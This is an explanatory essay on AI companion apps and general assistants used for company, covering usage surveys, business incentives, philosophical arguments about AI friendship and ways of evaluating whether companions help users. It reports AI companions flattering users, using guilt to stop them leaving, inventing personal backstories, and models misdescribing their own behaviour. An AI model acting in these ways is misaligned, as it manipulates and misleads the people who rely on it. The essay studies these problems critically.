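# Dependence and manipulation in AI companions: how to judge whether they serve their users

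## What AI companions are and why their effects are disputed

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build and sell systems for this purpose, and the best known are Replika and Character.AI. Many more people find company in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which also count as companions when someone keeps coming back for the conversation itself. Researchers, users and regulators disagree about whether AI companions are good for the people who use them.

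### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

Histories of AI companions usually start with ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects a patient's words back. It used a handful of rules to match patterns in the user's sentence and rearrange it, so a remark about being unhappy at work came back as a question about being unhappy at work. Some users credited ELIZA with understanding what they typed, though it understood none of it, and this tendency is still called the "ELIZA effect".

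Products whose stated aim was a lasting bond with the user came much later. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 as a chatbot for long-term emotional connection. Replika followed in November 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, says it grew out of a chatbot she made from the text messages of a friend who had died. The company says Replika had 2 million users within a few months and more than 40 million by 2025.

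Character.AI, which two former Google engineers opened to the public in September 2022, let users create characters and talk to those that others had published. It ran on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore converse about almost anything. By January 2024 the site drew 3.5 million visitors a day, most of them between 16 and 30. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing its costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits. ChatGPT appeared a few weeks after Character.AI, and people came to use it and similar assistants for company too. Someone can get help with a cover letter and later talk to the same system about a divorce.

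### How many people use them

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked a census-representative sample of 2,028 adults in Britain about the past year. They found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% did so weekly, and 4% did so daily. Younger people and heavy users of AI were the most likely to have done so.

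Most of this use happens outside companion apps. In the same survey, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 68% of the people who reported such use had turned to a general-purpose assistant and 5% to a product designed for companionship. That 5% amounts to fewer than two in a hundred British adults.

In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) reported a far higher figure for the dedicated platforms: 20% of 2,002 adults had tried one at least once. Part of the gap comes from the question, which also counted people who were only curious. Of those who had tried a platform, 31% had used it only once or twice. The sample probably explains another part. About 93% of respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite, so their panel seems to have overrepresented people already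 comfortable with AI.

American figures vary just as much with the wording. In February 2026, 10% of US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, the shares were 20% and 7%, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots* (2026). *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", but its definition includes anyone who had used a chatbot for their own amusement in the past six months. Only 20% of that group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to a chatbot when lonely, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

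So it seems that a large minority has tried AI for some kind of support, and that a small minority, perhaps one adult in twenty, uses it for company in a stricter sense. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* reports that the makers of the big assistants say companion-like use of their products is rare. This need not conflict with the British survey, because millions of people can have had such conversations even if they make up a small share of all the conversations on a service.

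### How companions earn money and learn to please

Companion apps earn money mainly from subscriptions to premium features, in-app token purchases and advertising. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie (Xingye in China), lists all three in its stock-market prospectus. Each gives a company a reason to keep its users. Longer chats leave more time to show advertisements. Tokens run out with use, so users who chat more may need to buy more. Subscribers pay the same however long they talk, and every reply uses computing time, so heavy use raises the company's costs. Subscription income depends instead on people not cancelling, whether because they find the app useful or because giving it up would be painful.

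Companies can also charge a subscription for a closer relationship with an AI companion. Replika has offered itself as a "friend" for free and as a "partner" or "spouse" to those who pay, which gives the company a direct interest in users wanting more than friendship. In September 2025, the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain their companion chatbots, including how they "monetize user engagement". Such an incentive is a reason to investigate a company, but it does not show that the company acted on it.

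A system can also become ingratiating without anybody planning it, because of how developers train language models. After its first training on text, a model can continue any passage but has no particular conversational style. Developers then show people pairs of replies to the same message and ask which is better. They use many thousands of these choices to train a second model to score replies, so that the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring reply. They then gradually adjust the language model towards replies that score well. If people choose the more accurate replies, the model becomes more accurate. But people also tend to like being agreed with, and where that affects their choices, the scoring model learns to reward agreement and the language model learns to agree. Character.AI similarly let its users rate each reply from one to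 four stars, and the ratings shaped how the character behaved afterwards.

Timing makes this worse because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, the approval used in training comes from brief, isolated exchanges, while people use the resulting system for months. In their trial, British adults talked every weekday for four weeks to versions of an open model that the team had made more or less relationship-seeking, meaning that the system invited a bond through simulated feelings, talk about itself and signs of personal interest. At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the more distant versions. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Over the whole month, participants found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the others. A developer who relied on first-day ratings would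 have chosen the relationship-seeking style for an appeal that mostly wore off.

That result concerns warmth, which is different from telling people they are right when they are wrong. It fits a wider trend. The same team tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Training on approval or a deliberate decision to make products friendlier could have caused the rise, and the trend alone is not enough to tell which. People in the business do treat eagerness to agree as a defect. Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi, told Axios that it remains the hardest problem in companion AI.

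### Five terms that are easy to run together

People arguing about AI companions often treat different complaints, such as "it lies" and "it hooks people", as if they were the same. Three of the key terms describe what a system does, and two describe what happens in the user.

Deception means causing or sustaining a false belief in the user. For example, a companion deceives a user who asks about its childhood if it says it grew up in a village by the sea and the user believes it. If the user asked for make-believe and knows the story is invented, the companion has not deceived them.

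Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is agreement or praise that a system gives because it pleases the user rather than because it is warranted. For example, a man describes his plan to put all his savings into a friend's restaurant, and the companion calls the plan brave and well thought out even though the figures plainly do not add up.

Manipulation is influence that works by getting round a person's judgement instead of giving it reasons. A user types that she is off to bed, and the companion replies that it will be sitting alone in the dark. She has learned nothing that bears on whether to go to sleep; she only feels guilty about it. (Researchers who audited the replies of companion apps to farewells found appeals of this sort.)

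Attachment is an emotional bond marked by seeking closeness, distress at separation and relying on the other for comfort and support. Someone who turns to an AI companion first after a bad day, and feels low when the service is down, is attached to it. People are attached in the same sense to spouses, parents and dogs, and this is not usually seen as a problem.

Dependence is continued wanting or use that no longer reflects how much a person enjoys or benefits from something, or that crowds out other parts of life. A student is dependent on a companion if he stays up until three talking to it, though it began to bore him weeks ago, and has stopped answering his friends.

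Any of these can occur without the others. A system might remind a widower every evening that it is software, never praise him without cause and never try to keep him talking, yet he may still cancel Sunday lunch with his daughter to be with it. The problem would show in how he spends his week, not in how the system behaves. Manipulation also doesn't require falsehood. Just as a user is about to log off, a companion can truthfully mention that the user's sister has not called for a month.

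The reverse case, a flattering system that people can easily leave, also appears in survey data. In the Elon survey, 35% of users said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, while only 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. Even if all of the 24% were among the 35%, at least 11% of users would have noticed the flattery without being strongly attached.

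Evidence that a companion avoids one of these problems is therefore only weak evidence that it avoids the others. For example, a maker who shows that a companion never lies has addressed concerns about deception, but users may still become dependent on it.

### Relief or engineered need

One argument for AI companions is that they offer company to lonely people, who can find human contact exhausting, frightening or out of reach. A companion is available at any hour and does not judge. Some researchers report better mood and less loneliness among users, and a few report fewer suicidal thoughts. Sara Megan Kay, who has written since 2022 about her "husband" Jack, a Replika character, rejects the idea that users like her are dupes: "We're lonely, not stupid," she told Axios. She says that she knows what Jack is, that he sometimes disagrees with her, and that he gave her what she had spent years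 failing to get from people.

Critics reply that this relief may create its own demand. A system trained to please, run by a company that profits when people keep using it, can ease loneliness for a while but leave a person with less reason to do anything about it. The worry is greatest for young people. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* reports that Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, concluded that companions carry "unacceptable risks" for teenagers and that nobody under 18 should use them. In June 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 39% of Americans thought chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, 19% thought they do more to help, and 27% were unsure. Adults under 30, who use chatbots for support the most, were the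 most negative, with 49% saying chatbots do more to hurt and 23% saying they do more to help.

Users are more positive about their own experience than the public is about companions in general. In the Elon survey, 77% said that they often or sometimes feel better after talking to their chatbot, and 16% that they feel worse. Neither finding refutes the other, because the public is mostly guessing about other people, while users are describing how they feel just after a conversation. Both sides of the dispute expect users to feel good at that point. They disagree about the following months, and about whether the companion adds to a person's other relationships or replaces them.

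Heavy use alone doesn't show whether a companion is good for its user. ElliQ, a talking robot for older adults, averages 50 interactions a day with each user, according to its maker. The maker can point to medicines taken on time and to the robot's reminders to contact other people. A critic can take the same number as a sign that users now talk mainly to a machine. To judge who is right about a particular user, we would need to know whether she sees her friends more or less often than before and whether she is less lonely.

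AI companions should be judged by changes in their users' loneliness, mood and time spent with other people. A companion's assurance that it cares is a product of its training, and a company has an interest in saying that it puts well-being first, so neither assurance is evidence of how users are doing. A companion's conduct should also be tested separately, although passing every such test would not show that its users are better off. Lies and attempts to make users feel guilty are warning signs that an observer can spot in an afternoon, long before any harm appears in someone's life. Some people will also argue that a lie wrongs the person who believes it even when it leaves them no worse off.

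## Could an honest companion be better than a human friend?

Some philosophers think that an AI companion that never lied to its users, flattered them or used guilt to keep them talking could be a better friend than many people are. Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, judge it plausible that technology will bring this about "in many cases", and they conclude that nobody has a duty to discourage such friendships.

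Their conclusion combines three claims: that a companion can be a friend, that it does its user good, and that it does more good than people do. No survey can settle whether a companion is a friend, because that depends largely on what friendship is. Whether it does its user good depends on what happens to the user, so it could help someone a great deal without being a friend, as a physiotherapist does. It could also do someone good, but less than an ordinary neighbour would.

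### The case for the companion

Munn and Weijers, together with John Danaher, another philosopher who defends friendship with machines, supply the parts of an argument in four steps:

1. Human relationships contain lies, flattery, neglect and exploitation.
2. Much of what friends give each other is attention, patience and good counsel.
3. A companion could give these reliably and without those faults.
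4. So for some people a companion could be the better friend.

Few people would deny that human friends tell white lies and pretend to listen. Munn and Weijers point out that the dependence, anxiety and depression that critics fear from chatbots also arise from human friendships, and that some apparent friends are con artists. Charles Barbour, reviewing a book by the philosopher Valerie Tiberius in Open Forum's *Artificially yours…*, adds that choosing some people as friends means leaving others out, which can be cruel.

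It is less obvious that attention and help make up much of friendship, because most people think the feeling behind the help matters too. In *Human-AI friendship*, Weijers and Munn (2022) try to separate the feeling from the help with a story about Charlie, who has just lost a loved one. Charlie's friend Shelly feels everything intensely and is soon so distraught that she needs looking after too. Sam, who is much less emotional, helps Charlie. Weijers and Munn conclude that we value warm feelings in a friend mainly as a sign of caring intentions and behaviour, and that this sign can be misleading.

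The claim about reliability is the weakest step. A companion is available at any hour and does not tire of its user. But Munn and Weijers also think we could be surer of a machine's good intentions than of a person's, since a developer can program in good intentions and leave out conflicting ones. This is a poor description of language models, because developers do not write a model's aims line by line, and training on people's preferences can teach it to flatter as well as to help. Developers therefore have to work to make a companion honest, and somebody else has to check whether they have succeeded.

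Munn and Weijers are also too quick to infer that users benefit. They treat years of paid subscriptions to Replika as a good reason to think that subscribers find the conversations rewarding. Many probably do, but a dependent user would also keep paying. They also cite the 34,000 members of a Facebook group called Replika Friends, but people who no longer enjoyed the app would be less likely to stay in such a group.

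Another problem is that the comparison is between people as they are now and what machines might become. Danaher himself made a more modest claim in a 2017 essay for the IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technology. He wrote that relationships with robots might be no better than human ones, but that he did not see why they would be much worse.

### How much friendship requires

Aristotle distinguished friendships that people value for their usefulness, for pleasure, and for the other person's character. Philosophers call the last kind virtue friendship and usually treat it as the ideal. Danaher's IEET essay lists four conditions often thought necessary for it: the friends share values and interests, present themselves honestly, regard each other as equals, and meet in varied circumstances. Friendships based on usefulness or pleasure require much less. For example, two people can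 enjoy playing tennis together regularly even if one lies about his job and family.

Danaher's later article, *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), argues that robots can plausibly meet even the ideal of friendship. It adds that even if they can't, they can fill other roles that friends play and improve friendships between people.

Ryland (2021), in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, shares Danaher's sympathy for robot friends but thinks he makes the ideal of friendship too easy to reach. Danaher says, for instance, that robots are already our "imperfect equals" because they are better than us at some things and worse at others. Ryland replies that the same is true of a phone, which can also go everywhere with its owner. Her phone's voice assistant will talk about dinosaurs for as long as she likes, but she does not think this makes it her friend.

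Ryland's solution is to let friendship come in degrees. The only requirement is good will on both sides. Other features that philosophers have treated as necessary, such as empathy, shared activities, equality and special duties to each other, make a friendship stronger but are optional. She gives three examples. With Bill from work, she has good will and shared activities, including drinks after work. With May, an online pen pal, she has good will, empathy and a sense of equality. With her old friend Sam, she has nearly everything on the list. All three are real friends, and Sam is the closest. Ryland thinks a robot could now be roughly the sort of friend Bill is, and a closer one as the technology improves.

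This supports the claim that a companion can be a friend, but counts against the claim that it can be the better friend. Ryland places today's machines near the bottom of her scale and says we cannot yet be best friends with one. Munn and Weijers use a different scale, which requires only good intentions on both sides and a clear majority of rewarding interactions. They hold that a friendship grows stronger as the good intentions strengthen and the rewarding interactions accumulate. A companion can do very well by this measure because it is always available. But if the good intentions were equal, someone who happily chats with an app for three hours a day would have a stronger friendship with it than with a sister she sees twice a year. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the scale.

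### Care and the appearance of care

Both of these generous definitions still require the companion to mean well, and the most familiar objection is that it has no intentions at all. Tiberius, whose book *Artificially Yours* came out in May 2026, told Sventek in *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* that ideal friends are close, enjoy doing things together, and each care about the other for the other's own sake. She argues that chatbots cannot be ideal friends because they cannot care about anyone, at least at present. She grants that they can be fun, give useful advice and help some people get better at conversation.

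Danaher answers that we can't see into anyone's mind, so we judge whether a friend cares by what she says and does over time. If a machine behaved just as well, he argues, it would be arbitrary to demand more of it.

Three essays from Oxford's Bernard Williams Essay Competition in 2025 reject the idea that AI systems are better friends than people, and two of them argue directly against this reply. *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship* (Klingsheim, 2025) says that Danaher confuses the evidence for friendship with friendship itself. In Klingsheim's example, Ala shares Pia's interests, tells her that he cares about her and behaves accordingly, but only because knowing her raises his social standing. He behaves like a friend but is at best a poor one. *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* (Prvulovich, 2025) adds that behaviour is not our only evidence.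 An audience does not believe an actor's grief is real, however well he weeps, because it knows that he is acting. We likewise know roughly how language models work, and Prvulovich thinks it very unlikely that predicting the next piece of text produces feelings.

The essays have the stronger argument. Behaviour is good evidence of care in people because we know that people can care, and because indifference usually shows eventually. Developers train companions to produce caring language, so the same words from a companion are much weaker evidence.

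Weijers and Munn argue instead that care does not need feelings. They cite people with depersonalisation disorder, a condition that can leave someone unable to feel love for family members they know they value. Such people can still be friends. If wanting good things for someone is enough, a machine with the user's welfare among its goals might qualify. Weijers and Munn also think it does not matter that somebody programmed the goal, since genes and upbringing give people their preferences too.

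The example shows that strong feeling is not necessary, but the person in it still has a mind and a view of what matters. Prvulovich objects that good intentions are not enough. A nurse may care about a patient, and the patient may like the nurse and enjoy every visit, without the two being friends. Part of what we want from a friend is to have been singled out, and general goodwill does not provide that.

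Ryland's weaker condition, good will, has a similar problem. She argues that social robots have good will because they are not hostile and their makers program them not to harm people. But lifts are also designed not to harm people, and that does not give them good will. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, object that such design does not show that a robot cares about anyone. This seems right for today's systems, and honesty does not change it, because a companion that described itself accurately would have to say that it does not care about its user as friends care about each other.

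If future systems could really care about their users, Klingsheim argues, that would create a different problem, because companies would still own and sell them. She imagines Anya, who buys an AI called Em for companionship. Em comes to care about Anya, who then sells Em to pay for a new car. The sale is sinister because Em can form attachments, the same ability that would make friendship possible.

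Munn and Weijers reply to a related worry by saying that unequal friendships are common and valuable, for example between people with and without intellectual disabilities. But those friends do not own each other. Ryland similarly distinguishes differences in ability from differences in moral and legal status. Dogs are a harder case for Klingsheim, since people buy them, love them and seem to be loved back. Her argument therefore also depends on her stated assumption that an AI capable of friendship would be much more like a person than a dog is.

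### Whether a user can be a friend to it

Most of this debate is about what the machine can feel or intend towards the user. Lott and Hasselberger ask instead whether the user can be a friend to the machine. Friends want each other to do well, for the other's sake. Lott and Hasselberger argue that this attitude makes sense only towards something with a good of its own.

They explain the idea by comparing a camel with a car. Sand in the fuel line is bad for the car, and cyanide is bad for the camel. But what counts as good for a car depends on what people want cars for, while the camel's heart and lungs keep it alive, and it would have needs even if nobody had ever ridden one. A chatbot is like the car because people built it for their own purposes, and those purposes determine what counts as its working well.

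Car collectors seem to be a counterexample, since some of them hardly drive the cars they look after. Lott and Hasselberger reply that a collector cares about the car's beauty, design or place in history. If he said none of this mattered and he was changing the oil purely for the car's sake, we would wonder whether he thought the car was alive.

A better objection is that users befriend a character rather than the software, and characters, unlike cars, can be happy or miserable. Lott and Hasselberger answer with an invented product called Lamentbot, which plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise. A bug that made the character cheerful would break the product, so human purposes determine even the character's supposed well-being. They make the same point about Replika, whose maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play in early 2023. It made sense for users to be upset about what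 they had lost, but not to worry that their companions were suffering.

Weijers and Munn think that people can care about things like chatbots for their own sake. Some environmental philosophers value rivers and ecosystems in this way, and some Replika users check on how their companion is feeling and try to cheer it up. The users' behaviour is weak evidence against Lott and Hasselberger, who accept that someone who mistakenly believes a chatbot can be happy could care about it as a friend. Their argument concerns users who don't make that mistake. Rivers are a harder case for them, because it is unclear what counts as having a good of its own, and they leave open whether a society or a sculpture has one. Even so, wanting a river to survive is different from wanting a friend to be happy. Lott and Hasselberger's argument looks sound for present companions, and making those companions more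 honest would not weaken it.

Lott and Hasselberger also call a technological fix for loneliness a "conceptual confusion", because they think only genuine friendship truly solves loneliness and no tool can be a friend. This goes too far, because loneliness is partly a feeling, and researchers can measure whether talking to a companion reduces it. Lott and Hasselberger accept that companions may benefit some people. But they do show that a user misses one of the pleasures of friendship, which is helping someone else flourish and being glad when it works. Someone could feel less lonely and still lack this, so a good study of companions would also include a question about whether users have anyone who needs them.

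### Users who know it is a machine

In 2006 Robert and Linda Sparrow published an influential objection to using robots in the care of older people. A robot that acts fondly may lead someone to think that it enjoys her company. The Sparrows argued that this deprives her of the truth, and that relatives and carers who play along take part in a lie. *Friends are not “electric” (characters)* (Coggins, 2025) identifies their article as the origin of the argument that bonds with such machines rest on a false belief. Sherry Turkle, who has long studied how people respond to these machines, likewise claims that users often come to believe that the machines need care and respond to it. She calls what the machines offer "pretend empathy".

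Defenders reply that human friends often deceive each other too. The sociologist Erving Goffman compared everyday behaviour to acting, and some philosophers have concluded that being a friend largely means playing the part well. If someone who feigns interest in our holiday photographs is still a friend, they say, we cannot rule out a robot as a friend because it feigns interest.

Coggins thinks they have misread the sociology. People who hide a stigmatised identity, such as a gay man who lets others assume he is straight, tend to reveal it to those they want as friends. They tell friends things about their lives that they keep from everybody else, but a robot has had no life to tell anyone about. Her evidence comes from people with something to hide and may not apply to every friendship, since children make friends without exchanging secrets. Still, a companion that confides in its user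 about a difficult childhood has to invent that childhood, so an honest one must either leave out this part of friendship or make clear that it is fiction.

The Sparrows' objection is much weaker if the user knows that she is talking to a machine. Hornsby (2025), in *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, denies that people and current robots are friends, but distinguishes users who believe they are friends with a robot, whom she calls delusional, from users who only imagine it in a game of make-believe. She holds that neither kind of relationship is inherently bad and that both may be of real value to some people, though less valuable than human friendship. Someone who enjoys an affectionate message that she knows a program wrote is no more deceived than someone who cries at a film.

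In *The Asymmetrical Friend*, the third of the Oxford essays, Yi Ng (2025) objects that a pleasant illusion is still an illusion. Yi Ng cites Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give people any experience they liked, and says most of us would refuse to plug in because we want friendship, not only the feeling of it. The essay also mentions *The Truman Show*, in which a man does not know that his whole life is a television programme. Hornsby's players, however, know what they are doing. Tiberius's distinction between being loved and feeling loved still applies to them, since a companion offers only the feeling. But a user may decide that the feeling is worth having for an hour in the evening, and it is hard to see how that would wrong anyone.

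It is less certain whether users who begin with make-believe continue to see it that way. Coggins cites several researchers who found that people tend to treat a machine as if it understands, even when they know it does not. Munn and Weijers report a survey in which 131 members of a Replika forum rated how human-like their companion seemed, giving an average of 4.22 out of 5. In related interviews, some light users did not count Replika as a friend because it was not human, while some heavier users saw theirs as a human person. Munn and Weijers present this as good news because it means the friendships feel real. On Hornsby's view, the same findings could be a warning that make-believe turns into belief with use. However, they do not show whether the heavier use or the belief came first, because people inclined to see a mind in the machine may use it more.

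A notice saying "I am an AI" shows that the company has informed users, but not what they believe. Researchers could find out by following new users for some months, asking them what they think happens when they close the app, and looking at the decisions they make. A woman who says her companion misses her may only be joking, but if she cancels a holiday to avoid leaving it alone, she at least partly believes it.

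Ryland responds differently to the charge of deception. She says that if friendship comes in degrees, we can call a robot a friend without suggesting that it loves anyone or feels empathy. That works only if the company also avoids suggesting these things, but Luka advertises Replika as "the AI companion who cares".

### Easy company and social skill

An AI companion that makes no demands may be bad for us even if it never lies. Lott and Hasselberger argue that close friendships require and strengthen honesty, patience, forgiveness and generosity, because friends have needs that conflict with ours. A companion has no needs, so it gives its user no practice in these virtues. Tiberius makes a similar case for what she calls "friction", arguing that putting up with difficult friends exercises our tolerance. She worries most about young people, who are still learning how relationships work. A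 chatbot that never causes grief, and that its user can switch off at will, does not prepare anyone for friendship with people.

Danaher calls a version of this the corrosion problem. People who get used to shallow, pleasant exchanges with machines may start to expect the same of their friends. He thinks the fear is overstated and that robots might even improve friendships between people. For example, an older woman who depends on her daughter for every meal and bath is not on equal terms with her. If a machine took over some of the work, the two might have more room to be friends. He also suggests that treating robots as if they were human could train us to feel for others. Ryland also thinks that befriending something very different from ourselves might make us more tolerant.

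Some philosophers predict that companions will make people more tolerant, and others predict the opposite. Neither prediction has much evidence behind it, and neither follows from what friendship is. The effect may depend on how much people use a companion. A therapist also listens without asking for much attention in return, and few people think that an hour a week of this makes patients less tolerant of ordinary conversation. Several hours a day with a companion might have that effect on a fourteen-year-old.

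Munn and Weijers think companions could teach social skills. Someone who is shy or awkward, or has been badly hurt by others, could practise with a companion without being judged, and then try again with people. They mention preliminary work on designing chatbots for survivors of sexual abuse, who may find it less intimidating to tell a machine what happened.

This only works, though, if the user is trying to learn, and many people open a companion to complain about their day or to put off doing something else. The companion also has to be able to detect the user's difficulty. A program that sees only text can point out that a message sounds curt, but it cannot detect that someone stands too close or mumbles. It also has to criticise users when criticism is due, and at some point send them to talk to somebody else. An honest companion would be better at criticism than a flattering one, and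 a developer could instruct it to act more like a coach and ask each week whether the user had phoned anyone. But it would still never be late, bored or in need of a lift to the hospital, so it would give the user little practice in putting someone else first.

Researchers can test whether AI companions train or erode social skill by following users over time. If companions train it, shy users should see more of other people after six months than similar people without a companion, and handle disagreements better. If companions erode it, shy users should do worse on both measures. Users' own reports of their progress are weaker evidence, because someone who mostly talks to a patient machine has few chances to notice that they have become impatient with people.

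### The company behind the companion

Unlike a human friend, an AI companion usually has an owner. *Embracing the robot* (Danaher, 2018) discusses the film *Blade Runner 2049*, in which a man called K lives with Joi, an artificial companion he owns and controls. Her maker programmed her to serve K's needs, and Danaher notices "a third-party lurking in the background" of their relationship. In real life that third party is the company that runs the service.

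Klingsheim thinks that companies' commercial interests prevent AI companions from being good friends, even if friendship requires only friendly behaviour. She argues that companies want people to use their products as much as possible, so they will design companions to "hook" users at the expense of other people and activities. A human who tried to monopolise someone's attention would be a bad friend or no friend at all. Her premise is too general, since flat subscriptions do not reward longer chats. But every company has some interest in keeping its customers, and users cannot easily see how that interest affects the replies. Coggins also worries about privacy, because robots almost always send what they record to their manufacturers, and a robot that people trust as a friend could get them to reveal secrets they would never knowingly tell a company.

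In his IEET essay, Danaher responds to the objection that a robot may turn out to act for its manufacturer and against its user by asking how this differs from the betrayals that are common between human friends. One difference is that a friend betrays the few people who trust him, whereas a company can change the behaviour of millions of companions in an afternoon, as the Replika update showed on a smaller scale. Another is that people can learn about a friend's motives from mutual acquaintances and past conduct, while a company's instructions to its model are usually secret.

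Honesty does not remove the problem. A companion could tell its user that a business runs it and profits when she renews, and that staff may read what she types, yet keep steering her towards renewal without saying anything false. It would help if the company had less to gain from her dependence, or if outsiders could check how it uses its influence. Weijers and Munn themselves suggest that companies may owe users a warning or compensation before closing a service, since closing it might amount to killing some people's friends.

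### Better than what?

Yi Ng concludes that an AI companion "cannot compete at all" with a human friend, because it is a tool and not a person. Prvulovich reasons that a system would have to be a friend before it could be a better one. These are reasons not to call a companion a better friend, but they do not show that a person always does the user more good, because something can be more useful than a friend without being one. Someone kept awake by worry at four in the morning may get more from a companion that answers than from a friend who is asleep. Yi Ng grants that a companion can be a lifeline for people in severe despair.

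Whether companions do more good than people depends on which people are available. Munn and Weijers have in mind users whose present situation is poor: people who cannot leave the house, live somewhere remote, have a severe disfigurement, or have good reason to be wary of others. They add that human–AI friendships are valuable only in so far as they do not replace or deter more valuable relationships. In their later article, *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good* (2025), they are more cautious about the present and write that such friendships can be valuable in some current contexts and many future ones.

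Tiberius would call a world in which chatbots replaced human relationships a dystopia, however much fun the chatbots were. She disagrees with Munn and Weijers about whether a companion can be a genuine friend, but they could all agree that a companion is good for a man who has not left his flat since his stroke and can now talk to it about football, provided that he still opens the door when his neighbour knocks. They could also agree that it is bad for a girl who no longer sits with her classmates at lunch because she has a companion. Researchers have begun to run trials that compare companions with human partners, but we can learn little about the man in the flat from a trial that supplies a friendly stranger, because he would otherwise have spent the evening alone.

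## Choosing what to measure and what to compare with

To judge whether an AI companion is good for a man who lives alone, we have to decide what to measure and what to compare it with. The companion's assurances, its maker's policies, and the rating the man gives as he closes the app are the easiest evidence to collect, but they don't show how he is doing a few months later.

### Assurances, policies and ratings

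A companion produces sentences such as "I care about you" and "I would never lie to you" because its training made them likely. They might still be accurate, so researchers have checked whether language models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran nine behavioural tests on models from six companies and asked each model to predict its own results. To test for flattery, for example, they challenged a model's correct answers to exam questions and counted how often it gave them up. The average correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One Llama model predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject, but it did. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI assistants in general, by about 15 percentage points.

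Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' answers to a questionnaire about their habits with 151 people's ratings of samples of their writing. The average correlation was 0.09. It was higher for wordiness (0.40), but models' descriptions of their own caution were no useful guide to people's ratings of it. On one trait, roughly a model's readiness to adapt and engage, the self-descriptions agreed much better with ratings by other language models (0.53) than with ratings by people (0.18). Contreras treats that difference as only suggestive, but it is a reason not to rely on one model's ratings of another. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-descriptions often failed to predict how models ranked on four personality traits. Some mismatches are harmless, since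 a model that describes itself as respecting other people's views may rightly advise against a harmful one.

These studies concern behaviour that an observer can check, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a companion missed its user.

A company's policy describes what it intends, and is useful because users and regulators can hold the company to it. But the replies users receive also depend on training, hidden instructions and updates. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources, that companies keep changing their models, instructions and memory features, so a companion's personality and limits can shift over time. The policy's wording may stay the same while this happens.

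Users' ratings come from people who have had the conversation, but they mostly record how it felt. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering AI system, a neutral one and one that challenged them, and then chose which to continue with. The flattering system got 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to report that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other systems to report that their choice gave the most useful advice.

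*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in real use. The share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than average for conversations that the researchers had flagged as potentially disempowering, for example because they might distort a user's values or actions. Ratings were lower when there were signs that a user's values or actions had changed for the worse, often because the user already expressed regret. Early ratings can also overstate a companion's lasting appeal, as they did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

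### What outcomes leave out

Outcomes are the most important evidence, but they take a long time to measure. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, between September 2024 and May 2026. Over such a period, a maker may replace the underlying model several times, in which case the published results describe a companion that is no longer available.

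Outcomes are also noisy. How lonely a woman is at the end of a year depends on her job, her health and whether her sister has moved away, as well as on her AI companion. If the companion lies to her, however, evaluators can find the lie in the transcript and know where it came from.

Evaluators also have to choose which outcomes count. A company that reports users' mood after a chat and a critic who reports how often the same users see friends can both be accurate and still reach opposite verdicts.

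A companion can also wrong someone without making him worse off. Suppose it gets a diabetic man to take his insulin by telling him that it will be heartbroken if he doesn't. He is healthier as a result, and he may never mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* points out that if manipulation were wrong only because it harmed the victim, there would be nothing wrong with manipulating people for their own good, which most people find implausible. The companion may still be justified, since on a common view a good enough purpose can outweigh the wrong. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because people use mild forms of it all the time to put each other at ease. Whichever view is right, someone has to read the conversation to find the manipulation, because the man's blood sugar readings won't reveal it.

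A company's policy is good evidence of what it has promised, and a companion's assurances are good evidence of what its users have heard, which matters in judging whether the companion misled them. We can detect deception and manipulation by reading transcripts, and find out whether users are better off by measuring outcomes.

### What it means to be better off

To choose which outcomes to measure, researchers need at least a working view of what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides the main theories into three kinds, based on pleasure, desire, or a list of objective goods.

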